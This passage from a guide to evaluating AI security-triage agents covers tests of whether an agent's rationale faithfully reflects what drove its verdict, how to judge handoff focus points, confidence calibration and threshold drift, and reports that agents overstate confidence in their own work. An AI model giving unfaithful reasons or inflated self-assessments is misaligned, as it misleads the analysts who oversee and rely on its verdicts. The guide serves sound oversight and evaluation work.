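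Pairs of real alerts are realistic, but they usually differ in more than one way, as TORA's did. Editing an alert lets the reviewer change one factor at a time, though the result is somewhat less realistic. If both methods point to the same factor that the agent didn't mention, the reviewer can be fairly confident that it affects the agent's verdicts.

### Valid arguments that did not drive the verdict

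An unfaithful rationale may still be a good argument. If the refused prompts and the forwarding rule are in the logs, where the investigator can check them, they justify investigating the clerk's account, whatever made the agent escalate. For a single verdict, whether the argument is sound often matters more than whether it is faithful.

Faithfulness matters when the SOC uses the rationale to predict what the agent will do next. A manager who reads 50 good rationales might let the agent close sign-in alerts on its own, expecting it to look for refused prompts and forwarding rules every time. If the agent was instead relying on the employee's department, the manager can't use those 50 rationales to predict much about how it will treat the next warehouse clerk. The SOC should therefore test faithfulness before it gives an agent more authority over a category of alerts, and focus on the reasons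 the agent gives for closing them.

A rationale can be faithful and still be a bad reason for the verdict. Suppose an agent writes that it closed an alert because the machine had "dev" in its name, and repeated runs confirm that changing the name reverses the verdict. The agent reported its reason accurately, but an attacker can compromise a development machine too, so the reviewer should reject the closure.

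## Judging the focus points passed to the next investigator

Each focus point proposes something to find out next. A question can be worth asking whatever the answer turns out to be, so a reviewer can judge each point on the day of the escalation. A poor list wastes the investigator's time while an attacker may still be active.

Eyes on the Glass explains that, in Teheran's experiment, VERA starts from TORA's conclusion instead of repeating its triage. VERA searches records that TORA could not see, such as records of the programs running on a machine. A mistake in the handoff can therefore carry over into the investigation.

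### Four tests

A focus point should be specific enough that the investigator can tell when the job is done. "Did anyone add a mailbox rule between 02:14 and 08:00?" is specific enough, but "Investigate the clerk's account for suspicious activity" is not. The data needed to answer a focus point must also exist. For example, an investigator needs network records to find out whether a machine connected to an outside address, and Eyes on the Glass lists three cases, out of 16 from the first shift, in which VERA had no network records.

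Some of the focus points should be able to turn up evidence against the agent's hypothesis. In the invented record of the payroll clerk's sign-in from Lisbon, the first focus point is to phone the clerk, who might confirm being in Lisbon and creating the forwarding rule. Another is to list the messages that the rule has forwarded, which mostly measures the damage. That is worth knowing, but if every focus point were like this, the investigator would be assuming the takeover they are supposed to check.

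Precise hypotheses are easier to prove wrong, and a reviewer should not mark them down for that. Eyes on the Glass' *Operational Handoff* (2026) for the fifth shift describes cases in which an attacker had guessed a password. In at least two of them, TORA named the wrong account. In one, it also estimated that the attacker had been on the machine for 290 minutes before the machine looked up a control server, when the logs showed about five. If TORA had written only that "an account may be compromised", it would have avoided these errors but given VERA much less to check.

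The list should also cover the gaps noted in the rationale. A program can partly check this by looking for a focus point that matches each missing field or failed query. In its summary of the first shift, published by Eyes on the Glass, TORA conceded that VERA should have begun work on the alerts from the unidentified machine by finding out what the machine was. VERA had no tool for filling gaps in the inventory, so it needed to pass that question to someone who could answer it.

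Finally, the order of the focus points should reflect how long each takes and how urgent it is. Phoning the clerk takes minutes and could settle the case, so it should come before a two-hour examination of the clerk's laptop. But if the forwarding rule is still sending mail outside the organisation, the investigator should switch it off first, even though that won't show who created it.

A question can also deserve to rank high because its answer would change the response. TORA escalated two alerts about a domain named like a software repository and suggested that build software might have automatically downloaded a malicious package. If so, the alerts would have been just as serious, but the SOC would have had to check the build system as well as isolate the machines.

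### How far an answer can move the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how well a question separates attacks from benign activity. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before the check, *a* the share of attacks in which the answer is yes, and *b* the share of benign cases in which it is yes. The chance of an attack is then

after a yes: *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

after a no: *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

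The table starts from a 30% chance of an attack and uses invented rates for three questions about a machine that an attacker may control.

| Question | Yes in attacks | Yes in benign cases | Chance of attack after yes | Chance of attack after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it contact one outside address at regular intervals? | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Did PowerShell run on it that day? | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
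| Is a known attack tool on its disk? | 40% | 1% | 94% | 21% |

If the answer to the question about regular contact is yes, the chance of an attack is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. The PowerShell question is much less useful. An agent could truthfully write that PowerShell activity is consistent with an attack, but it is almost as consistent with ordinary work. Finding an attack tool would make an attack almost certain, but not finding one would still leave a 21% chance. A list of only questions like the one about the attack tool could confirm the agent's hypothesis but would rarely rule out an attack.

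The estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the starting estimate. For the question about regular contact, a yes has a 34% chance and would raise the estimate to 79.4%, while a no has a 66% chance and would lower it to 4.5%. The weighted average is 0.34 × 79.4% + 0.66 × 4.5%, or 30%, which is the starting estimate. A yes can therefore raise the estimate only if a no would lower it. A reviewer can check this without numbers by asking how the agent would interpret a no. If the agent would explain it away, perhaps by suggesting that the attacker had deleted the records, a yes is weak evidence too.

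Rough rates are good enough for comparing questions. If regular contact occurred in 20% of benign cases instead of 10%, the probability that the case is malicious would be 66% after a yes and still 5% after a no. A SOC can estimate the rates from past investigations or ask its investigators for them.

If two independent checks, each as good as the one for regular contact, both came back no, the chance of an attack would fall to about 0.5%. The checks would not be independent if, for example, they relied on the same faulty sensor.

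### What trials of competing hypotheses found

Intelligence analysts call a clue's power to distinguish between explanations its diagnosticity. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, built a method around it called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he describes in a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence for and against each, then make a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They identify the most diagnostic items and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

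An agent could use the same idea when it writes focus points. It would list at least one benign explanation alongside its attack hypothesis. If it expected a question meant to distinguish the two to have the same answer under both, it would drop that question.

Trials of the full method have been disappointing. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use the method after half a day's training or to work without it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's size. The correct answer had a 46% probability.

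The training made analysts more likely to consider diagnosticity: 20 of the 25 using the method did so, compared with 8 of the 25 others. But only 3 of those using the method took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the others. The two groups chose the right tribe about equally often, in 9 of 25 cases with the method and 8 of 24 without it. The method has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with. In a SOC, the equivalent mistake would be to forget that most alerts are benign.

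In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 people judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the method were no more consistent in their probabilities than those who didn't, and they gave weight to evidence that favoured neither explanation. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people using the method tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence.

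Participants in these experiments weighed evidence the researchers gave them, so the results apply less to choosing what to look for next. Still, a SOC has little reason to make its agent fill in a matrix. It would do better to have the agent state the starting probability and estimate how often each answer would occur in attacks and in benign cases.

### Measures from the investigation

Once an investigator has worked the case, the SOC can check how useful the focus points were without waiting for an outcome. Four measures are easy to compute:

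- **Share followed:** the points that the investigator pursued, divided by all the points on the list. Points that the investigator rejected should be counted separately from those that nobody had the data to answer.
- **Share that returned evidence:** the points that produced an answer, divided by those pursued. A clear no counts, because it can lower the estimate.
- **Unanticipated findings:** the important findings that no focus point had asked about.
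- **Refutation rate:** the hypotheses that the investigator rejected, divided by those that the investigator resolved.

Unanticipated findings are the most useful for improving the agent, especially when they recur. In 7 of 16 cases in the first shift, VERA found that the malicious program was running under a different account from the one TORA had named. Eyes on the Glass' *Shift 4* (2026) reports the same correction in 8 of 12 cases. TORA could see who was signed in when the alert fired, but not which account had started the program. A standing focus point, "Which account started the program?", would cover this. Someone has to add it, because TORA never receives VERA's corrections.

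No focus point could have led to some other findings. In four cases from the first shift, TORA correctly noted that other machines had looked up the same malicious domain, but the handoff didn't identify those machines, so VERA could not investigate them. If VERA followed few focus points in such cases, the cause would be the software connecting the agents.

The refutation rate is harder to interpret. VERA marks each of TORA's hypotheses as confirmed, refined or refuted. The table combines VERA's reports on six shifts, ending with Eyes on the Glass' *VERA — Shift 7 in Review* (2026).

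| Shift in 2026 | Cases | Confirmed | Refined | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–27 March | 16 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 March–3 April | 15 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–10 April | 15 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| 13–17 April | 12 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 20–24 April | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 4–8 May | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **81** | **11** | **62** | **0** | **8** |

VERA did not refute any of the 73 hypotheses it resolved, but some of those it recorded as "refined" contained substantial errors. In one case from the fifth shift, TORA linked ransomware activity to a user's active session. VERA found that the user had logged out 39 minutes before the malicious program started under another account, yet it recorded the hypothesis as refined. Eyes on the Glass' *Operational Handoff* (2026) for the week of the second shift describes a case that TORA handed over as a possible first contact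 with a control server. VERA found that the attacker had already reached a domain controller, a server that manages the network's accounts. A SOC would learn more by splitting each hypothesis into claims about the machine, the account, the malware and the timing, and counting the errors in each.

The test data also made refutation unlikely. VERA's randomly generated records seem to have nearly always contained signs of an intrusion. In the last five shifts in the table, VERA closed none of its 65 cases as benign. If almost every machine looks compromised, confirming that one is compromised is weak evidence that the hypothesis was good.

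In a live SOC, a refutation rate of zero should cause concern. The earlier cost example justified escalating alerts with a 2% chance of being an attack, and investigators should reject the attack hypothesis in about 98% of those. A high refutation rate may therefore mean that the agent is escalating the right alerts rather than forming poor hypotheses.

### How focus points steer the investigator

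An investigator may follow a focus point just because it is on the list. People often give too much weight to the first explanation they receive, an effect called anchoring. They may then look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some. In that case, the investigator's verdict is not an independent check on the agent's, and the fact that investigators followed most of the points does not prove the points were good.

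The design of TORA's handoff creates this risk. According to Eyes on the Glass, VERA's first step "anchors the investigation to TORA's hypothesis" before VERA examines any new records. Its *Operational Handoff* (2026) for the third shift reports that a forced-escalation rule had "locked in certain assumptions" about the account and the domain lookup, and that VERA had to correct them in most of the cases it investigated. Anchoring did not stop VERA from finding these errors, but the reports cannot show which errors it missed.

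A good handoff can also steer an investigator away from a false lead. In May 2026, someone tried 106 times to guess a password on a machine, and about five hours later the machine looked up a domain linked to an attack tool. Eyes on the Glass' *TORA — Shift 7 SHIFT-20260508-024510 in Review* (2026) explains that none of the attempts had succeeded, so TORA concluded that the attacker must have got in another way. Without that conclusion, an investigator could have spent hours on the password attempts.

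The same shift included a case where the main question was too narrow. TORA escalated an alert about a phishing email and asked whether the recipient had entered a password on a fake login page. VERA found a malicious program that had started running on the machine under another account at least 17 minutes before the email arrived. VERA never established whether the recipient had entered the password. An investigator who had phoned the recipient, been told "no" and closed the case would have answered TORA's question but missed the intrusion.

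A fault in the handoff during that shift was an accidental test of how VERA works with less context. Seven of the 25 alerts concerned phishing emails, the first phishing alerts in the experiment. The software that passed cases to VERA had no field for email details, so it dropped the sender, the delivery path and what the recipient had done. Eyes on the Glass' *Shift 7 Review* (2026) reports that VERA still reached accurate verdicts by reconstructing events from machine and network records, though it had to do more work with less direct evidence.

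Teheran writes that VERA didn't know these were phishing cases. However, VERA's report discusses TORA's phishing hypotheses, so VERA probably got the idea from them, even though it did not receive the email details. The episode suggests that VERA could manage without those details, but it does not show how VERA would perform without TORA's hypotheses and focus points.

A SOC can test the focus points by withholding them from a random sample of escalated cases. The investigator gets the alert and access to the data, writes a list of questions, works the case and records a preliminary verdict. The investigator only then opens the agent's list and pursues anything left on it. A SOC that escalates ten alerts a day and does this with one in ten would have about 30 cases after a month. If a delay could let an attack spread, the SOC should leave the case out of the sample or assign a second investigator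 who has the full handoff.

The SOC can then compare these cases with ordinary ones. If investigators with focus points make the same important findings sooner, the points are saving time. If investigators without focus points find more things the agent did not anticipate, the points may be narrowing the search. The investigators' own lists also show which of the agent's questions they would have asked anyway.

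If the investigator is an AI, the SOC can run the same case with and without the focus points, as long as the second run has no memory of the first. It can also shuffle the points in non-urgent cases to check whether investigators mostly pursue whichever comes first. If they do, the share of points they follow reflects position more than quality.

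## Testing confidence scores before and after outcomes are known

A SOC can use a confidence score to decide which verdicts to accept and which to check, but it first has to establish what the score means. The 91% in the invented record of the payroll clerk's sign-in could be the chance that the activity is an attack, the chance that the verdict will match the outcome, or a rating of how strong the case for escalating is. The first two are the same number for an escalation, but for a closure they add up to 100%, so an 82% chance of being right leaves an 18% chance of an attack. A rating isn't a probability, so outcomes can't show that it is too high or too low.

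In its first shift summary, published by Eyes on the Glass, TORA reports that it gave all eight alerts it closed a score of 82%. If that was the chance that closing the alert was right, each alert had an 18% chance of being an attack. That is 36 times the 0.5% threshold in the earlier cost example, so TORA should have escalated all eight. But 18% is implausibly high, because the alerts were for dead domains that valid rules already marked as noise. The score was probably a rating of how well the alerts fitted the pattern for closing. The 42% on the alert TORA held is even harder to interpret, because holding an alert doesn't predict whether it is an attack.

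The chance of an attack is the most useful of the three, because a SOC can compare it directly with a threshold based on costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose escalating when this chance is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the agent should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of being an attack. With the costs in the earlier example, that threshold is about 0.5%. The agent would then be right to escalate an alert with a 2% chance of being an attack, and it should log a 2% probability of attack, even if that looks odd beside the decision to escalate.

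In the simulation, this rule led to much lower losses than a rule that escalated only at 70% or more. However, the two rules differed in their thresholds as well as in whether the scores were calibrated, so the comparison doesn't show how much calibration helped. The simulation also included a safety rule to escalate "highly uncertain" alerts, meaning those with a 45% to 55% chance of being an attack. That rule could never change a decision, because all those alerts were already far above the 9.1% threshold. Alerts close to the threshold are the ones that need extra care.

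### Four ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number, but models tend to give one of a few high, round numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which nearly all stated scores were close to the maximum, whether or not the answer was right.

A second way is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it answers immediately with "malicious" or "benign", an evaluator with access to these probabilities can use them as a score. A review cited in the same paper found them more reliable than stated confidence, but training can reverse that. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on text-based games and simulated shopping. Before training, the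 model's average certainty about its tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, average certainty was a worse predictor than guessing in at least two of the three environments, because it tended to be higher when the model was going to fail.

Agreement among repeated runs is a third source, and it fails when the agent makes the same mistake every time. Khanna and colleagues, who trained CrowdStrike's triage model, had it answer eight times for each of 2,048 alerts. Early in training, all eight answers were wrong for 39.5% of the alerts. When Canale repeated a triage run at the model's most predictable setting, all 169 verdicts stayed the same, including the wrong ones. Majority voting doesn't solve this. The version Tsegai and colleagues tested still closed more than 40% of the attack alerts.

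The fourth way is to train a separate model to read the agent's reasoning and predict whether the verdict is right. This has worked best in triage so far, but it needs many labelled alerts, and the scores can become unreliable as the alerts change.

### Tests that need no outcomes

A reviewer can start by checking whether the scores vary. If an agent gives every closure the same score, the SOC can't use the scores to decide which closures to check. TORA's eight closures were nearly identical cases, so a shared score of 82% was reasonable, but a shared score across a mixed set of alerts would be suspicious.

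The reviewer can also remove supporting evidence and rerun the alert, as in the tests of faithfulness, and compare the scores as well as the verdicts. The verdict may change, so the reviewer should convert every score to a chance of an attack before comparing scores. For example, a closure with a 70% chance of being right becomes a 30% chance of an attack. If the score for the clerk's sign-in stays at about 91% without the refused prompts and the forwarding rule, it doesn't depend on the evidence that the rationale cites.

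Running the agent repeatedly on the same alert can reveal overconfidence even when nobody knows the outcome. Suppose ten runs produce six escalations and four closures, each with a stated 90% chance of being right. The activity is either an attack or benign, so at most six of the ten verdicts can be right, and the average score is at least 30 points too high. Averaging the highest possible accuracy for each alert over many alerts gives an upper limit on the agent's overall accuracy. When all ten runs agree, they set no limit for that alert, since all ten could be right.

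Another test is to ask the agent in separate calls how likely an alert is to be an attack and how likely it is to be benign. The two answers should add up to 100%. If the agent answers 70% and 50%, they add up to 120%, and the SOC's decision may depend on how it worded the question. The size of the error is |*a* + *b* − 1|, where *a* and *b* are the stated chances of an attack and of benign activity.

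Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this test on 160 texts, each of which could have one of three labels. For every label, they asked in separate calls whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. When they used token probabilities from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the two probabilities in a pair differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. In 196 pairs, both probabilities were below 50%. When the model stated its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.122, but 70% of its answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A SOC should therefore test the same kind of score that it uses in production.

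Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, did better, with an average error of 0.064. Its answers vary slightly between identical requests, but that variation would account for an error of only about 0.013. Jev's errors were larger when there were more than two possibilities. Its probabilities for the three labels, requested separately, added up to 1.14 on average. If a SOC asks separately about an attacker, an employee and faulty software, the answers may not be consistent with each other.

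Passing these tests shows that the scores are coherent, meaning that they fit together, but not that they are calibrated. An agent's scores could range from 85% to 95%, fall when the reviewer removes evidence and add up correctly, even though only 2% of the alerts were attacks. Failing a test can show that scores are miscalibrated. If the stated chances of attack and benign activity add up to 120% on average over a set of alerts, at least one of them must be too high on average, because the true shares add up to 100%.

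### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and ranking

Once outcomes are known, the reviewer can check the confidence scores against them. Let *s* be the stated chance that a verdict is right, *y* be 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *N* be the number of verdicts. Scores are calibrated if, for every value of *s*, the share of right verdicts equals *s*. Reviewers commonly use three measures to compare scores with outcomes.

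Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the scores and the results. The reviewer sorts the verdicts into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / *N*) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual scores:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum over verdicts of (*s* − *y*)².

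Ranking ability is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Its usual name is AUROC, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. (A value below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to have the higher scores.)

The three measures can give conflicting results. The invented agents below were each right in 76 of 100 verdicts, and the ECE uses a separate bin for each score.

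| Agent | Stated scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% on every verdict | 0.00 | 0.182 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on 40 verdicts (34 right), 80% on 40 (30 right), 60% on 20 (12 right) | 0.06 | 0.179 | 0.63 |
| C | 99% on the 76 right verdicts, 90% on the 24 wrong ones | 0.22 | 0.194 | 1.00 |

Agent A has a perfect ECE, but its score doesn't help anyone find the wrong verdicts. Agent C has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet it would be the most useful, because the SOC could accept verdicts at 99% and check those at 90%. A SOC can often repair scores like C's with recalibration, which uses past outcomes to convert each score into a better one. Standard methods keep the scores in the same order, so they can't make A's scores any more useful for finding wrong verdicts.

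If an agent's true chance of being right is *p* and it states *s*, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)². This is smallest when *s* equals *p*, so the agent scores best by stating its confidence honestly. ECE doesn't create the same incentive, because an agent can get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy every time, as A does.

Confidence scores can be accurate on average but far off for particular kinds of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave language models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and inferred how accurate each model expected to be from how often it passed the decision to a human. GPT-5-mini's expected accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low for one group of loan applications to 27 points too high for one group of online comments. A SOC should therefore measure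 calibration separately for each kind of alert, and separately for closures and escalations.

Small errors in confidence matter near the threshold for closing an alert. With the costs in the earlier example, an agent should close an alert only if it has at least a 99.5% chance of being right. If it overstates that chance by one percentage point, it will close alerts with up to a 1.5% chance of being an attack, three times the acceptable risk. The agent's closures would be too risky even though its ECE of 0.01 would look excellent.

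### How many outcomes the measures need

Suppose that an agent states 90% on 50 verdicts and 45 turn out to be right. That is a perfect match, but 50 verdicts is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the observed share, *n* is the number of verdicts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *r* at 0.9 and *n* at 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. The agent could be wrong one time in five or one time in 25. Narrowing the interval to about three points either side would take nearly 400 verdicts at that score.

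Small bins also inflate ECE. In a bin of five verdicts at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated agent would show an average gap of about 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy by chance alone.

Closures are harder to test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of an agent's closures are attacks, a SOC would have to establish the outcomes of about 600 randomly chosen closures and find no attacks among them. Most SOCs never learn the outcomes of most closures.

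In Eyes on the Glass, Teheran planned to check whether the lower scores from TORA's first shift corresponded to weaker cases, and mentioned scores of 91%, 72%, 67% and 42%. Those four scores can't settle the question. A single verdict scored at 72% could turn out right or wrong, and either result is compatible with a 72% chance of being right. If two of the four verdicts proved right and two wrong, random scores would still be highest for the two right ones one time in six.

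The full set of 16 escalations doesn't settle the question either. VERA refuted none of the hypotheses behind them, so there were no failures for a low score to predict. Three escalations were errors when judged against Teheran's intended verdicts, including the two with the lowest scores (72% and 67%). That is mildly encouraging because it suggests TORA's score responds to missing context. But both alerts came from the same unidentified machine and lacked the same fields, so they count as little more than one case.

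### How CrowdStrike restored a usable score

Khanna and colleagues used 388,336 labelled CrowdStrike alerts from Windows machines for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks for validation and 42,686 from the week after that for a final test.

The triage model writes out its reasoning before it labels an alert. That reasoning usually includes a conclusion such as "the detection is malicious", which makes the matching label almost certain to come next. The label's probability therefore showed only that the label agreed with the written conclusion, and it was extremely high whether the verdict was right or wrong.

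The team's solution was to train a second model, which they call a calibrator:

1. The triage model answered four times for each training alert.
2. The team marked each answer as correct if its label matched the analyst's.
3. They trained another copy of the same base model to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".
4. In use, software reads the log-probabilities of those two words, *c* and *i*, and computes the chance that the label is right as *e*^*c* / (*e*^*c* + *e*^*i*).

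The calibrator answers without writing out its own reasoning, so its answer isn't determined by a conclusion it has already written. In one example, security software had flagged PowerPoint for process injection (hiding code inside another running program). The triage model recognised that Windows had started PowerPoint in a normal way and labelled the alert benign. The calibrator gave that verdict a score of 0.99.

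The same base model could not do this job without training. Its scores clustered around 0.731, which is what the formula gives when the two log-probabilities differ by 1. When nearly all the scores are the same, a threshold lets through either almost everything or almost nothing. No useful threshold reached the required 98% precision (the share of closed alerts that were benign), so the system could close no alerts with high confidence. Training the calibrator helped even when the triage model was untrained, whereas training the triage model alone made no difference. A larger untrained judge might spread its scores more widely, but a SOC should check that before relying on one.

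### How the threshold drifted

To choose a threshold for closing alerts, the team sorted the benign verdicts in the validation data by score. They moved down the list and stopped before agreement with the analysts fell below 98%. They then used the score at that point as the threshold for the following week, without adjusting it. The table compares the result with that of a model that labels alerts without reasoning and uses its token probability as the score. Recall is the share of all benign alerts that the system could close.

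| System | Validation precision | Validation recall | Later precision | Later recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 98.9% | 7.2% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning with calibrator | 98.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |

At 90.8% precision, about 92 of every 1,000 closed alerts were malicious, compared with the 20 that analysts had been willing to accept. By the earlier calculation, closing alerts at the higher rate makes sense only if a missed attack costs less than about 5,400, compared with 25,000 at the rate analysts had accepted.

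The drift also makes the system's main advantage look larger than it is. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a blog post about the research, reports that recall on benign alerts rose from 21.8% to 64.8% "at the same high precision". The post gives the 98% precision target but omits the 90.8% that the system achieved, which the paper does report. Since the label-only model's precision stayed at 98.3%, part of the 43-point gain came from accepting many more wrong closures. A fair comparison would set both thresholds to give the same precision on the later data.

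Drift also affected the label-only model. At a looser threshold, its precision on benign alerts fell from 95.7% to 89.2%. Its strict threshold may have held up because it closed only the clearest cases. For malicious verdicts, the reasoning system's precision at its threshold barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.9%. The loss of precision was therefore concentrated in closures, where a SOC is least likely to notice it.

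Khanna and colleagues attribute the drift to the triage model's lower accuracy on the later data, and recommend continued monitoring and regular recalibration. A threshold can drift even while a model's ranking remains excellent. Canale found this with a malware classifier trained on three months of files. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986 over the next eleven months, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A SOC should therefore keep checking a random sample of recent closures and measure the precision its threshold achieves.

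CrowdStrike's precision figures measure agreement with analysts, whose verdicts supplied the labels, so the calibrator could have learned to give high scores to verdicts that repeated the analysts' habitual mistakes. The paper reports precision at chosen thresholds instead of calibration error, so its results show that the highest-scoring verdicts were more reliable, but not that a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being right. Most scores were very high or very low, which would leave few cases in the middle to test.

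### Models that always stated 0.9

Canale's fine-tuned triage models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number. Canale's safety rules required a confidence of at least 0.9 to close an alert, so the models always met that requirement.

The constant score also hid large differences in quality between fine-tuned versions of the model. In Canale's redesigned system, 25 attack cases depended on the model. One version lost 15 of them, another lost 4 and a third lost none, but the confidence score was 0.9 throughout for all three. A reviewer could have spotted the constant score in a few dozen log entries without knowing any outcomes.

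The two Gemini models that Canale tested did not have this fault, but their stated scores were still poor, with Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. An agent that always stated 50% would get 0.25. Canale recommends, but did not test, leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and calculating a score outside the model's text, for instance by calibrating the probability of its verdict on held-out alerts. CrowdStrike's results suggest that this probability would not work if the model reasons before giving its verdict, so a separate calibrator is the safer choice.

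### Overconfidence in agents

Agents that do vary their scores often set them much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent using the same model then examined each finished solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
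|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were too high and barely distinguished working solutions from broken ones. Predictions were unreliable even when the models agreed. Before any work had started, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

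These models are no longer the strongest, and they usually failed on the benchmark that supplied the tasks, which leaves more room for overconfidence. The gap could be much smaller in triage. The experiment is still a good reason not to let an agent's rating of its own work decide whether an alert gets closed.

The second agent's estimates were better calibrated when it was asked to look for bugs first. In one case, a one-line fix failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, having found that another part of the program would still drop the new field. Across all tasks, this instruction cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

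For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount for working and broken solutions, so they were no better at separating the two. Simple recalibration achieved a far lower ECE, 0.01, but left the ranking as weak as before. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for broken solutions, but the difference could be due to chance. A SOC that tries this method should check whether it improves AUROC, because recalibration is a simpler way to lower scores that are uniformly too high.

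Training on outcomes can improve stated scores too. Hathidara had a small model state its chance of completing a task at every step, and rewarded it with 1 − (*s* − *y*)², where *s* was the stated chance and *y* the eventual result. This reward is one minus the Brier score, so the model did best by stating its true chance of success. On a household game used in training, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

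In tests on recorded attempts, training improved the confidence scores' ranking, raising AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79–0.86, and it matched or beat the trained scores in two of the three environments. In live play, the trained model's scores often identified from the first step which tasks it would fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

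A triage agent's confidence score could likewise mostly separate easy kinds of alert from hard ones. If the agent gives high scores to stale phishing domains and low scores to unusual sign-ins, the overall AUROC may look good even though the scores don't separate correct sign-in verdicts from wrong ones. The reviewer should therefore compute AUROC within each kind of alert, and check whether the score predicts correct verdicts better than the number of searches or the length of the rationale does.

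## How reliable human reviewers and model judges are

Most of the checks described so far depend on a reviewer's judgement, and reviewers make mistakes. A SOC should therefore test its reviewers, both human and model, as it would test a detection tool, by measuring their sensitivity (the share of flawed rationales they flag) and specificity (the share of sound rationales they pass). It needs both measures because a reviewer that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

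### How well analysts explain their own verdicts

Human analysts, the obvious standard for an agent's rationales, often struggle to explain their own decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from that SOC. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and explain why in writing.

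The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of them, or 37%. (The paper's case-by-case results add up to 23.) Eleven analysts recognised that some developers' traffic was harmless, but only one could say why. Another analyst's explanation for a case was "action was prevented, it is OK". Neither confidence nor experience was a good predictor of who would explain well. Analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of machines.

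This was a small study in one SOC, and some analysts may have known the reason but explained it badly in writing. The researchers who marked the explanations also knew the right answers and never accepted an explanation for a wrong verdict, so sound reasoning that led to a wrong verdict got no credit. The paper also lists one case as a false alarm but describes it as a true alarm in a footnote.

The result is still a reason not to compare an agent with an imaginary analyst who always explains decisions well. A SOC can instead ask its analysts to explain a sample of the same alerts, mix their explanations with the agent's, and have reviewers mark both to the same standard.

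Analysts also differ widely in how they investigate, and a common procedure can make their assessments more accurate. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with senior analysts at a Dutch SOC to write a four-stage process for judging network alerts, then tested it with ten first-tier analysts and 200 alerts. Analysts who followed the process were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment than those without it.

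### A scoring sheet

Reviewers also need a common procedure. The scoring sheet should describe what earns each score, because "3 out of 5 for reasoning" can mean something different to each reviewer. The sheet below is one possible version.

| Check | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
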